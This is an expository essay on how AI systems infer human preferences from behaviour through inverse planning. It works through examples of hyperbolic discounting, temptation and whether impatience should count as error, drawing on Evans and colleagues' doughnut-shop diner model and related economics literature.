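# Which human deviations count as error when AI infers preferences from behaviour

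## How preferences are inferred from the choices of a flawed agent

Inverse planning is a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. A researcher models how a person with certain wants would plan and act, records what the person actually does, and infers the wants that best explain the record. AI researchers use it, along with its close relative inverse reinforcement learning, because few people can state their preferences in the numerical form a machine needs, while records of their choices are plentiful. But people often fail to choose what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the case of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model in which this person simply likes smoking will predict their behaviour very well but, by the smoker's own account, will be wrong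 about what they value.

Accurate prediction gives little protection against inferring the wrong preferences. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the Alignment Forum's series on value learning, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A system that represents the goal could get all 100 right, but a small error in its model of the plan drops it below 99. A developer who keeps whichever system predicts best may then keep the one that is wrong about the person's values.

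### From actions back to utilities

The name "inverse planning" comes from Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, who proposed in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) that people infer each other's mental states in roughly this way. They start from the principle of rationality, that people tend to take the actions they expect to satisfy their goals. *Social cognition*, a chapter of an online textbook on probabilistic models, illustrates this with a vending machine. Button A gives a bagel nine times in ten, and button B gives a cookie nine times in ten. If Sally presses B, an observer who began with even odds should now be 90% confident that she wants a cookie.

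If button B is faulty and gives either food with equal chance, pressing it still indicates a 70% chance that Sally wants a cookie, because she would probably have pressed A if she wanted a bagel. If both buttons mostly gave cookies, her choice would reveal nothing about her tastes, because the evidence in a choice comes from the alternatives the person passed over.

The general version needs a few more parts. There are states the world can be in, actions open to the agent, and a transition function giving the chance that an action in one state leads to another. The utility function, which reinforcement learning papers call the reward function, is a set of numbers for how much the agent values each outcome. The planner turns utilities and beliefs into actions. Once a researcher has fixed a planner, every candidate utility function implies a probability for every sequence of actions, and Bayes'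 rule runs the calculation the other way:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{agent}) \times P(\text{agent})$$

The last term is the prior, meaning how plausible the researcher took each kind of agent to be before seeing any behaviour.

Most planners in this literature choose by the softmax rule. In the notation of Evans and colleagues, the probability C(a;s) of taking action a in state s is

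$$C(a;s) \propto e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}_s[a]}$$

where EU is expected utility: the utility of the action itself plus whatever the agent expects to collect afterwards, given how it expects to act later. The noise parameter α sets how reliably the agent takes its best action. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows without limit the agent always picks the best option, so (confusingly) a high noise parameter means little noise. The recipe is still in use. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) has nearly the same rule, with the estimated cost of the best remaining plan in place of expected utility, and inverts it to recover goals and beliefs together.

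Suppose the smoker has two options each morning, smoking or abstaining, and there are only two candidate utility functions. One gives smoking a value of 1 and abstaining 0, and the other reverses the numbers. If α is 2 and later consequences are ignored, an agent who values smoking smokes with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, and an agent who values abstaining smokes with probability 0.12. If the two functions are equally likely at first, observing one morning of smoking raises the probability that the smoker values smoking to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. After ten in a row, the odds are about 485 million to one.

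Assuming a noisier agent only slows the inference. With α at 0.5, one cigarette raises the estimated probability that the person prefers smoking to only 62%, but ten give odds of almost 150 to one. Random slips should go in both directions, so they are a poor explanation for a daily habit. If a person keeps missing a preferred option for some systematic reason, a model that allows only for random error will eventually infer that the person doesn't prefer it.

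### The slots of an agent model

To reach a different conclusion about the smoker, the researcher has to give the model another way to explain the smoking. Evans and colleagues describe an agent using five quantities, which fall into four groups. They tested their model on an imaginary diner walking past doughnut shops.

| Slot | Symbols | What a daily cigarette means if it goes here |
|---|---|---|
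| Utility function | U | The smoker values smoking above abstaining |
| Beliefs | p(s) | The smoker has the facts wrong, perhaps about the harm |
| Planning biases | Y, k | The smoker values abstaining more, but a cigarette within reach wins |
| Random noise | α | The smoker slipped, and tomorrow may well go differently |

Here k measures how steeply the agent discounts delayed rewards. Y indicates whether the agent discounts them at all and, if so, whether it foresees the resulting changes of mind.

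Many utility functions can fit the same behaviour, as a third candidate in the two-option example shows. This candidate is a smoker who values abstaining, but whose planning bias makes the cigarette look better by one unit at the moment of choice. They smoke with probability 0.88, just like the person who values smoking. Ten mornings of observed choices all but rule out the unbiased abstainer, but do not change the relative probability of the other two.

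When a model omits a bias, the behaviour that bias produces is attributed to other parts of the model, and the attribution can change as data arrive. Steinhardt and Evans show this with Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last one. They fit two models to her choices. One assumes she is optimal apart from random noise. The other also allows that she may be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. After six days of delay, the optimal-plus-noise model implies with high confidence that Alice cares less about finishing than about avoiding the work. An optimal agent without noise would have done the task on day one or never, so when she finishes on the last day, the model explains the whole sequence by high noise. Its estimate of the task's value to her, which had fallen during the delay,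 jumps back to roughly where it stood before day one. The model has therefore attributed her procrastination first to her utility function and then to noise. The model that allows for discounting never implies with high confidence that she doesn't care.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Exponential discounting multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by δᵗ, where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. Each extra step of delay reduces the value by the same proportion, so the ranking of two dated rewards does not change as time passes. For example, an exponential discounter who prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 in 25 weeks to 15 in 26 (Crawford 2012, *Behavioural Economics*, lecture slides).

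Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value by 1/(1 + kt) instead. That curve drops steeply at first and then flattens, so an agent's ranking of two rewards can reverse as they get closer. Evans and colleagues describe an agent who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. If dollars are treated as utility and k is 1 per day, tomorrow's $110 is worth 55 now, less than the immediate $100. But $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or 3.44, while $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or 3.23. So the agent plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. With these numbers, the preference switches once the smaller sum is less than nine days away, and any k above 0.1 produces some reversal. In slides for a talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues note that every form of discounting other than exponential leads to inconsistency over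 time.

### Two senses of error

The word "error" has two senses in this work. In the descriptive sense, it means a departure from what the model's ideal planner would do with the same utility function. That ideal varies between models. The optimal agent in the 2016 paper doesn't discount future rewards, whereas the optimal agent in standard reinforcement learning discounts them exponentially. Someone who is consistently impatient would therefore be in error under the first model but not the second.

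In the normative sense, an error is something to remove when acting on a person's behalf. Calling a habit an error in this sense is a claim about how others ought to treat the person, and it doesn't follow from calling the habit an error in the descriptive sense. A psychologist could fit a hyperbolic discounting model to a smoker's choices purely to predict cigarette purchases. The psychologist would still use every part of the model, because good prediction depends on the bias as much as the utilities, but would take no view on whether the smoker ought to smoke.

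Inference yields an estimate of the whole agent, including its utility function, beliefs, biases and noise. If a developer passes only the utility function to an assistant or a recommender, the machine pursues those utilities with its own planner and information. It will therefore work around a smoker's habit if smoking was modelled as a result of discounting, but serve the habit if smoking was modelled as part of the utility function. The modelling choice thus settles what counts as good for the smoker, even if nobody considers that question separately.

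Researchers usually infer preferences so that an artificial agent can act on them. Steinhardt and Evans say the ultimate goal of learning a reward function is to guide an artificial agent's behaviour, and the talk slides list helping people overcome their biases as one hoped-for result. In an essay on goal inference, Christiano urges researchers to focus on modelling mistakes and on the difficulty of finding a policy better than the one they are learning from. A system that only had to match the smoker's behaviour could copy it, including the mistakes.

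Recommendation is the obvious commercial use of inferred preferences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application: a team working with Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Researchers are also applying richer models of the user to recommendation. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) cites one study in which recommendations that accounted for users' mental states increased consumer trust, and another that inferred users' intentions from partial records of their actions.

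Economists have worked on the same inference problem since the 1980s, in structural econometrics. Rawat and Rust's survey shows that this field and inverse reinforcement learning arrived at nearly the same mathematics, including the softmax rule. In the economists' models, the agent chooses perfectly, and its choices look random only because they depend on passing tastes that the agent feels but the observer can't see. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning treats the same randomness as failure to optimise. A cigarette smoked on an unusual day is therefore a satisfied preference to the economists but a mistake in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust add that there is still relatively little work in either field on agents of limited rationality.

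Many welfare economists treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on had they reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises this approach for implicitly assuming that each person contains a rational agent constrained by that person's psychology.

Gruber and Köszegi's *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001) compared two models of smokers. In the standard "rational addiction" model, smokers weigh the pleasure against the full future cost and carry out their plans. In the other, smokers also look ahead but discount hyperbolically, so they can want to quit and fail. The paper found that smoking fell after American states announced a cigarette tax rise but before they imposed it, which rules out smokers who ignore the future. Both models predict that fall, so it is not evidence for one over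 the other.

The advice to government still differs a great deal. If smokers are carrying out their own plans, the best tax covers only the harm they do to others. If they are time-inconsistent, it should also reflect the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at around $30 a pack, a hundred times the estimated harm to others. Even modest inconsistency raised the best tax by at least a dollar a pack in their simulations. *Anti-smoking policies and smoker well-being* (2015) points out that smokers' predicted responses to a price rise are the same whether or not they are time-inconsistent. Some economists have therefore begun to look beyond purchases and study how smokers' reported well-being changes after anti-smoking reforms.

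## How the models separate temptation from preference

A person who eats a doughnut may like doughnuts best, or may have given in to temptation while wanting something else. Evans and colleagues designed their model of a hyperbolic discounter so that a program could distinguish these cases from behaviour alone. Its utility function holds the full value of every outcome, however late it arrives, and the planner does all the discounting.

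### The discounting agent

The paper's unbiased agent adds up utilities without regard to when they arrive. The discounting agent also has a counter, d, for the number of steps between the present and the moment it is imagining. Its expected utility for taking action a in state s is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

Expected utility is still the utility the action gives now plus the utility the agent expects later, but the hyperbolic weight reduces each amount. The second term applies the same formula to the next state s′ and the next action a′, with d increased by 1, and averages over the outcomes the agent considers possible. This repeats until the imagined journey ends. If k is 0, every weight is 1 and the formula describes the unbiased agent again.

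To work out the second term, the agent has to predict what it will do next. Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they make this prediction. The naive agent applies the softmax rule at delay d + 1, so it assumes its future self will still discount outcomes by their delay from today. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to 0 before predicting, which makes its prediction correct, because both types choose with d = 0 when the time comes to act. A naive and a sophisticated agent can therefore behave differently even if they have the same utilities and impatience, because the naive one is wrong about its own future choices.

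Economists look for the same distinction in real people. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the naive attitude as "This time is different". They suggest that people who mispredict their own behaviour are at least partly naive, and that people who use commitment devices, which restrict what they can do later, are at least partly sophisticated. Someone can be partly both, but the 2016 model's type variable Y allows only no discounting, naive discounting or sophisticated discounting.

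A complete agent in the model is the tuple

$$\theta = (p(s),\, U,\, Y,\, k,\, \alpha)$$

which gathers the five quantities introduced earlier, from beliefs to noise. Evans and colleagues give each component its own uniform prior between fixed limits, so every permitted value starts out as likely as any other. They then replace the continuous quantities with a grid of values and enumerate, which means applying Bayes' rule to every possible agent on the grid. The program stores intermediate results for reuse, a technique called dynamic programming, to keep the computation manageable.

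*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, includes a program that infers a procrastinator's preferences from behaviour. The program considers eight values for the reward, five for the noise parameter and five for the discount rate k, which makes 200 combinations. It can only assign probabilities to those combinations, even if none of them describes the procrastinator accurately.

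### A doughnut shop on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues place their diner on a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Each restaurant gives two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later. In the online book's interpretation, the first reward is how good the food tastes and the second is how good the person feels after eating it. This split lets the model represent food that is especially tempting at close range.

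The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from the paper. The example sets k to 1 and ignores noise and the effort of walking. A doughnut shop is three steps away and gives the diner 10 on arrival, then −8 one step later. A café is five steps away along the same road and gives 2 on arrival, then 8 one step later. From the start, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90 to the diner and the café is worth 2/6 + 8/7 = 1.48, so the diner sets out for the café. At the doughnut shop's door, the doughnut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6, which is more than the café, still two steps away, at 2/3 + 8/4 = 2.67.

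| Diner's position | Value of the doughnut shop | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 3 steps from the doughnut shop | 0.90 | 1.48 |
| 2 steps from the doughnut shop | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| 1 step from the doughnut shop | 2.33 | 2.10 |
| At the doughnut shop's door | 6.00 | 2.67 |
| Totals without discounting | 2 | 10 |

A naive diner doesn't foresee the reversal. At the start, this diner values the doughnut at 0.90 and the café at 1.48, assumes the same comparison will hold at the shop door three steps later, and expects to walk past. A sophisticated diner predicts the actual comparison at the door, 6 for the doughnut against 2.67 for the café, and so knows that the direct road ends in a doughnut and is worth only 0.90 from the start. If a detour reaches the café in seven steps without passing the shop, it is worth 2/8 + 8/9 = 1.14, so the sophisticated diner takes it. With these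 payoffs, this diner would accept a detour of up to nine steps. Without a detour, the sophisticated diner would walk to the doughnut shop, knowing that the trip would end with eating a doughnut.

In the paper, the naive diner takes the shortest path to the café but turns into a doughnut shop just before reaching it, having ignored another branch closer to the start. This route is informative because it is inefficient whether the diner prefers doughnuts or vegetables. Someone who simply wanted a doughnut should have gone to the nearer branch. The sophisticated diner takes a longer route and reaches the café.

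Whether the sophisticated diner did better depends on when the diner judges, so calling the doughnut a lapse means siding with the diner's earlier self. A footnote in the online book describes this conflict between an agent's selves at different times. The self at the start does better if the agent is sophisticated, while the later selves do better if it is naive. In the example, a diner at the doughnut shop's door would have valued going in at 6, but the sophisticated diner takes a detour and never becomes that self.

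### What the model infers from the diner's routes

Assuming the diner knows the neighbourhood, the model can explain the naive route only if the noise is very high or the diner is a naive discounter. If the diner is naive, the café must be worth more than the doughnut, because otherwise the diner wouldn't have set out for it. But it can't be worth too much more, because then the diner would have kept walking.

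This range can be wide. If the doughnut's illustrative payoffs stay fixed, at a total of 2, and the café's two payoffs are scaled up or down together, a naive diner with k = 1 follows the observed route only when the café's total is between about 6.1 and 22.5. Below that range the diner prefers the doughnut from the start, and above it the diner still prefers the café at the doughnut shop's door.

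The sophisticated route also requires a balance. The café has to be worth the detour, but if it were worth enough the diner could pass the doughnut shop safely and wouldn't need one. With the seven-step detour, the café's total has to lie between about 7.9 and 22.5. Evans and colleagues find that the café's utility and the discounting strength k have to be in balance to explain the route best. A diner who values the café more can make the same detour as long as temptation is stronger too, so the route doesn't settle either quantity separately. (If the diner may be misinformed, a closed noodle shop offers yet another explanation.)

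The paper's third example combines three trips by the same diner, who eats at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, reaching the café by the same long detour as before. The model still gives a probability of 0.59, plus or minus 0.05, that the diner prefers the café.

The detour explains how a model can infer that a diner prefers the option chosen less often. A diner who prefers the café but expects to give in at the doughnut shop has a reason to take the long way round to the café, while one who likes doughnuts best does not. The diner who prefers the café may still eat doughnuts on other days, when no route avoids the temptation. Evans and colleagues' figure shows a closed road on one of the other two maps, and their text explains that a sophisticated diner who can't avoid the temptation may go straight to the nearest doughnut shop.

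A model without time inconsistency infers the opposite, that the diner prefers doughnuts, because the diner chose them more often. It can explain the trip to the café only as noise. To account for a whole detour this way, it must assume that the diner's choices are very noisy, which also makes its predictions about the next meal vague.

The probability of 0.59 is modest, equivalent to odds of about 1.4 to 1, and if the priors treat the two restaurants alike then the model started at even odds. The result also depends on the priors the modellers chose. Evans and colleagues report that the probability rises above 0.59 as they lower the prior probability of high noise. The prior on types probably matters too. If it is split equally among the three types, the model assigns a two-thirds probability to the diner being time-inconsistent before observing any choices, and a modeller who considered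 such people rare would get a result below 0.59. The example shows that a program can reasonably infer a preference for the option someone chose less often, but not how confident the program should be.

Another example shows that a model with discounting can still infer that a person cares rather little. In their talk slides, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper, which is due in eight days. Writing the comments lowers the person's utility by 1, and each day the promise is outstanding lowers it very slightly. Once the comments are done, they bring a benefit R on each remaining day. An unbiased agent without noise either does the work promptly or never promises. A naive discounter may promise and then do nothing, which is worse than never having promised.

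Suppose, again for illustration, that k is 1 and R is 0.6. Prompt comments would bring six days of benefit, or 3.6 in total, for a cost of 1. But on any given day, waiting until tomorrow reduces the cost the agent feels from 1 to 0.5, and the lost day of benefit feels like only 0.3, so the agent waits. Seen from today, a second day of delay would save just 0.17 and lose 0.20, so the agent expects to do the work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same calculation and waits again.

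Evans and colleagues gave their models the behaviour of an agent who promised to help a friend and never did. Both the model that assumed optimality and the model that allowed for discounting inferred that the agent placed a low value on helping. The discounting model's estimate was higher because steep discounting accounted for some of the inaction, but it was still low because the agent might also not have cared much.

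Allowing for discounting makes a larger difference to the models' predictions. The online book describes a procrastinator much like Steinhardt and Evans's Alice. With two days left, the model that assumes optimality gives a probability of only 0.005 that this person will do the task at the last minute, while the model that allows for discounting gives a more plausible figure of about 0.2.

### Where the impatience goes

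When the model gives a 0.59 probability that the diner "prefers" the café, it is comparing undiscounted totals, which in the doughnut example are 10 for the café and 2 for the doughnut shop. But the diner never weighs the options at five to one during the walk. The ratio is only about 1.6 to one at the start, and it favours the doughnut for the last step.

The undiscounted totals roughly match how a hyperbolic discounter would compare the restaurants from far away. The hyperbolic curve flattens with distance, so a diner far from both restaurants gives nearly equal weight to all four payoffs. If the doughnut shop were 100 steps away and the café 102, the diner would favour the café by about 4.7 to one, and with more distance the ratio would approach five to one. This gives a modeller some justification for using the undiscounted totals as the utility function, since many people regard the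 judgment they make away from temptation as the better one.

However, the diner may never have held this view about that particular meal. Suppose the walk had begun one step from the doughnut shop. The diner would then have preferred the doughnut throughout, by 2.33 to 2.10 at first and by 6 to 2.67 at the door, and would have broken no plan. Under the model, with the same utilities and k, this diner would still count as someone who prefers the café and ate a doughnut because of a bias.

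The 2016 model has no hypothesis for steadily impatient people, who always give later rewards less weight and never change their mind about it. Cheung (2024), in an encyclopedia entry on discounting, compares four kinds of people choosing between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Two discount exponentially, one more impatient than the other. A third discounts hyperbolically, and the fourth is "quasi-hyperbolic", with an extra bias towards the present. The 2016 model includes someone who doesn't discount and two versions of the hyperbolic discounter, naive and sophisticated, but neither of the exponential discounters.

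An exponential discounter who multiplies value by 0.7 for each step of delay would choose the doughnut in the worked example. At the start of the route, this diner values the doughnut at 1.51 and the café at 1.28, and at the doughnut shop's door the values are 4.40 and 3.72. Both values grow by the same proportion, so the diner ranks the doughnut first from any distance and never detours or changes plans. Any constant factor below about 0.73 gives the same ranking.

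If this diner repeatedly walks straight to the nearest doughnut shop, the program can easily explain the behaviour by assigning doughnuts the higher utility, which treats the diner's impatience as a taste for doughnuts. It could also model the diner as a hyperbolic discounter who lacks a safe route to the café, which attributes the impatience to the discounting parameter k and leaves it out of the preferences. It cannot infer the correct description, which is that this person would get more from the café in total but consistently cares less about what comes later.

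The mismatch is starker with money, where a modeller usually assumes that more is better. Suppose the earlier choice between $100 and $110 faces someone whose daily discount factor is 0.9. For this person $110 tomorrow is worth $99 today, so they take $100 now. They also take $100 in 30 days over $110 in 31, for exactly the same reason. An undiscounting agent would wait for the $110 both times. A hyperbolic discounter might take the $100 today, but would always choose the $110 in the distant pair, because

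$$\frac{110}{1+31k} > \frac{100}{1+30k}$$

for every k of zero or more. Someone who keeps choosing the earlier sum in both pairs therefore fits none of the three types. The program must treat that person as noisy, or else conclude that they get more utility from $100 than from $110.

The model can thus represent impatience only as a form of inconsistency, and the inferred utility function leaves all of it out. Anyone who uses that function to advise people also adopts the normative assumption that a person's real preferences give later outcomes at least as much weight as earlier ones. Within the paper, this could be read as a simplification, since the paper needed only a few types of agent to show that a program could infer preferences and biases together.

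The online book suggests that exponential discounting might accurately describe the time preference of some rational agents, and adds in a footnote that models for inferring human preferences should be able to represent this. It also models an exponential discounter who chooses a ski resort every year for ten years. Tahoe always gives a utility of 1. There is a 10% chance that Chile gives 5 every year. Otherwise it gives nothing, and the skier can find out which only by going.

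Ignoring the example's third resort, a first trip to Chile is worth half a unit less to the skier, on average, than a trip to Tahoe. But it adds an expected 0.4 in each later year, because the skier would go back only if Chile turned out to be good. A skier who doesn't discount and has nine years left values that gain at 3.6 and tries Chile. A skier who halves the weight of each successive year values it at just under 0.4 and stays with Tahoe. The second skier is steadily impatient and hasn't miscalculated or given in to temptation, but a program with no hypothesis for steady impatience would have to attribute the choice never to visit Chile to something else.

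The book's later chapter on inferring biases and preferences together keeps the hyperbolic constant and the distinction between naive and sophisticated agents, and adds a limit on how far ahead the agent plans. It still has no parameter for a constant discount factor.

Adding exponential discounters would be technically easy. It would take one more agent type and one more parameter, and Evans and colleagues' enumeration would still work on the larger grid. But the modeller would then have to decide whether the inferred discount factor is part of what the person wants, like the utilities, or an error to be set aside, like the hyperbolic discount rate k. The observed behaviour would be the same in either case, so it couldn't settle the question.

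Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, treats inaccurate beliefs and time inconsistency together as forms of human "suboptimality". It separately distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their informed ones, which are roughly those they would have if they knew the relevant facts. This distinction gives a natural reason to correct for a diner's belief that a closed restaurant is open, but not for the sophisticated diner's impatience, because that diner already knows every relevant fact, including what will happen at the doughnut shop's door. Removing the temptation from the inferred preferences requires a further premise about which of the diner's evaluations should count.

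### What onlookers' judgments can show

Because the diner is imaginary, Evans and colleagues couldn't ask the diner whether their model's inferences were right. They compared the inferences with the judgments of human onlookers instead, assuming that people are experts at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In their first experiment, Evans and colleagues divided 120 participants into two groups and showed one the naive route and the other the sophisticated route. Before seeing the route, participants saw two earlier trips that suggested the diner preferred the café. They then rated four explanations of the new trip from 1 to 3. The explanations were common ones from a pilot study in which people wrote their own. Those for the naive route were temptation by the doughnut shop, a wish for variety, a preference for doughnuts, and the café being too far away. Those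 for the sophisticated route were avoiding temptation, a wish for variety, enjoying the walk, and wanting to try the noodle shop. On average, participants rated temptation highest for the naive route and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one.

This is decent evidence that people find such explanations natural. It is much weaker evidence of how people discover a preference in the first place, because participants already knew from the earlier trips what the diner liked. After watching a diner go to the café twice, anyone would find temptation an obvious explanation for the same diner eating a doughnut. In the paper's second experiment, where participants saw no earlier trips and didn't know what the diner knew, they favoured explanations based on false beliefs and ordinary preferences over time inconsistency.

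Variety was also popular in the pilot study, but the model can't represent a preference for it, because its utilities depend on the diner's location and action, not on what the diner ate last time. A diner who chose doughnuts for a change from vegetables would be satisfying a real preference, but the model would have to attribute the meal to temptation, noise or a fixed liking for doughnuts.

The third experiment tests preference inference more directly. From three trips, the model had inferred that the diner preferred the café with probability 0.59. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people the same trips and asked which restaurant the diner preferred. The paper reports that 54% chose the café, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, and describes this as a majority who agree with the model.

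That interval looks too narrow. For 54% of 50 people, 7 points is about one standard error, so a 95% interval would be roughly 14 points either way, from 40% to 68%. The result is 27 people out of 50, and 50 coin tosses would produce at least 27 heads about a third of the time. The experiment therefore can't show that most people would infer a preference for the café.

The result provides some evidence against the simpler theory that people judge preferences by counting choices. If they did, nearly all of them should have answered that the diner preferred doughnuts, but only about half did. The paper suggests that the others recognised the detour as an attempt to avoid temptation. That explanation fits the first experiment, although random guessing would also produce an even split.

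The closeness of 54% and 59% is weaker support than it appears, because the 54% is a share of people and the model's 59% is a degree of confidence. If all 50 participants had been 59% confident that the diner preferred the café, and had given the answer they thought likelier, they would all have chosen the café. We would expect a share near 59% only if people gave each answer with a probability close to their confidence in it, or if their individual opinions happened to vary in a way that produced that share.

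The choice of restaurants may also have influenced the participants. People already think of doughnuts as tempting and vegetables as healthy, but the model doesn't use these associations. If the restaurants swapped names but kept their positions, the model would make the same inferences with the labels exchanged. People might be less willing to believe that a diner had taken a long detour to avoid being tempted by vegetables. The paper reports no such swap in either experiment, so the ratings could partly reflect what participants thought the diner ought to eat.

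Even a larger study with better controls would not settle whether the café was better for the diner, or whether an assistant should steer the diner towards it. If 95% of onlookers agreed that the diner had given in to temptation, that would be good evidence about how people explain each other's behaviour, and a program that had to talk to people about their choices would do well to use the same explanations. But the onlookers could not observe the diner's wellbeing. They saw the same few lines on a map that the model was given, and their answers may have matched the model's because both rest on the assumption that the earlier, cooler judgment is the real one.

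Evans and colleagues describe the paper as only a first step. Their two priorities for further work are to apply the approach to more realistic settings and to develop alternatives to human inferences about preferences as the standard for evaluating these algorithms.

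## Whether discounting the future is a mistake

An assistant that sets aside a person's hyperbolic discounting still needs a way to weigh the future against the present, and the inferred utility function doesn't provide one. The assistant could ignore delay, discount at a constant rate, or hold the person to the ranking of options they had at the start. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses a small example about a gym to show why none of these is the obvious replacement.

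Someone at a gym's front desk can go home, which is worth 0, or buy a membership, which is worth −1. One step after buying it, they can still go home, or they can exercise, which is worth −16 immediately and 30 one step later. They weight a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t). At the desk, they value buying the membership and then exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they prefer that to going home. But once they have joined, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

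What the person does next depends on how they deal with the change. A resolute agent, in Skalse and Abate's terms, sticks to the ranking it had at the start, so it joins and exercises. A naive agent joins and then goes home, so it loses 1 and gains nothing. A sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise and goes home without joining. All three have the same utilities and discount curve. Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, all three kinds of agent do what an optimal agent would do. They conclude that under any other kind of discounting, there is no unambiguous sense in which one course of action is "better" than another.

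Evans and colleagues' diner model has no resolute type, meaning a diner who sticks to a plan despite temptation. If a diner walks past the doughnut shop only because they are sticking to a plan, someone using the model would infer that the doughnut didn't tempt them enough.

The table shows what an assistant at the front desk would advise under each of four possible standards. The last column adds a variation in which the benefit of exercise is 20.

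| Standard | Benefit of 30 | Benefit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own discounting, with correct foresight | Go home | Go home |
| The ranking the person holds at the desk | Join and exercise | Go home |
| Steady discounting by half at each step | Go home | Go home |
| No discounting | Join and exercise | Join and exercise |

With a benefit of 20, the person never wants to exercise. Joining and exercising is worth −2.33 to them when they are at their desk, and exercising would be worth −6 after they joined. They don't break any plan or make any wrong prediction. An assistant that ignores delay would still send them to the gym, because the benefit of 20 is more than the total cost of 17.

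Removing hyperbolic discounting can therefore mean correcting a change of mind, a failure to foresee that change, or impatience itself. The utility function in the 2016 model corrects all three, because it leaves out every effect of delay. The choice of standard would also affect which option is better for the diner. The café is better with no discounting, but the doughnut is better with steady discounting by a factor below about 0.73 per step.

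The usual case for calling hyperbolic discounting an error is an argument about the change of mind. It goes roughly like this:

1. If someone's ranking of two dated rewards reverses as the rewards approach, and they have learned nothing new, they are being inconsistent.
2. Inconsistency of this kind is a defect.
3. The ranking they made from a distance is the one that speaks for them.
4. So an assistant should disregard the ranking they make close up.

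### When a reversal is not a change of mind

Much of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting doesn't show anyone changing their mind. In a typical experiment, people choose between $100 now and $120 in a week, and also between $100 in a year and $120 in a year and a week. Many take the $100 in the near pair and the $120 in the distant one. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, points out that these people have stated preferences about two different pairs on the same day. To find out whether their preferences reverse, the experimenter would have to ask them again in a year.

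Callender relies on the economist Yoram Halevy's distinction between three conditions. Stationarity means that adding the same delay to both rewards never changes their ranking. Consistency means that the ranking of two rewards with fixed dates doesn't change as time passes. Invariance means that the person's attitude to a given delay is the same whatever today's date is. Any two of these imply the third. Someone who gives the typical answers breaks stationarity, but this implies a later reversal only if their attitude to delay stays the same. If they grow more patient over the year, they may well stick with the $120.

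Few experiments have tested all three conditions on the same people. Callender describes one in rural Nigeria by Janssens and colleagues, who offered people choices at two different times. They found that 43.4% of participants broke consistency, but only about half of those had also broken stationarity. More people broke invariance than either of the other conditions. People who broke consistency but not stationarity were more likely to be short of cash, and Callender explains that their incomes had dropped unexpectedly. It would be odd to call their change of mind an error.

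The diner model assumes that each diner has one set of utilities and one discount rate for the whole record. If something the map doesn't show changes on the way to the café, such as the diner's hunger, the model has to explain the new route by discounting, noise or another of its fixed quantities. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, a review of the economics, avoid this by comparing what a person wants in advance for a given situation with what they want when it arises. A runner who skips training because of a twisted ankle has made an inconsistent choice, but may have had consistent preferences throughout. Ericson and Laibson also prefer "present-focused" to the usual "present-biased", because "bias" implies a "prejudgment that the behavior is a mistake". The possible causes they list for present-focused behaviour include temptation, a real risk that the other party won't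 pay, and distorted forecasts of the future.

### Hyperbolic discounting as a response to risk

A person can discount hyperbolically because they are unsure how risky it is to wait. Said, in *Hyperbolic discounting*, a blog post, explains this argument, which comes from a 1998 paper by Peter Sozou. Suppose a promised reward has a constant chance per month of falling through, known as the hazard rate and written λ. The chance that the promise survives for t months is then e^(−λt), so someone who knows λ should discount exponentially. Someone who doesn't know λ should average over the possible values. If small hazard rates are likelier than large ones in the way an exponential distribution describes, with an average of k, the result is exactly the hyperbolic curve:

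$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

Intuitively, risky promises tend to fail early. A promise that has survived for several years is probably safe, so a few more months of waiting shouldn't reduce its value by much.

Said gives the example of people who prefer $50 now to $100 in six months, but prefer $100 in nine months to $50 in three. Suppose, for illustration, that they divide a reward t months away by 1 + kt, with k = 0.25 per month. The $100 in six months is then worth 100/2.5 = $40, so it makes sense to take the $50 now. In the later pair, the $50 is worth 50/1.75 = $28.57 and the $100 is worth 100/3.25 = $30.77, so it makes sense to wait, and the switch involves no temptation or miscalculation.

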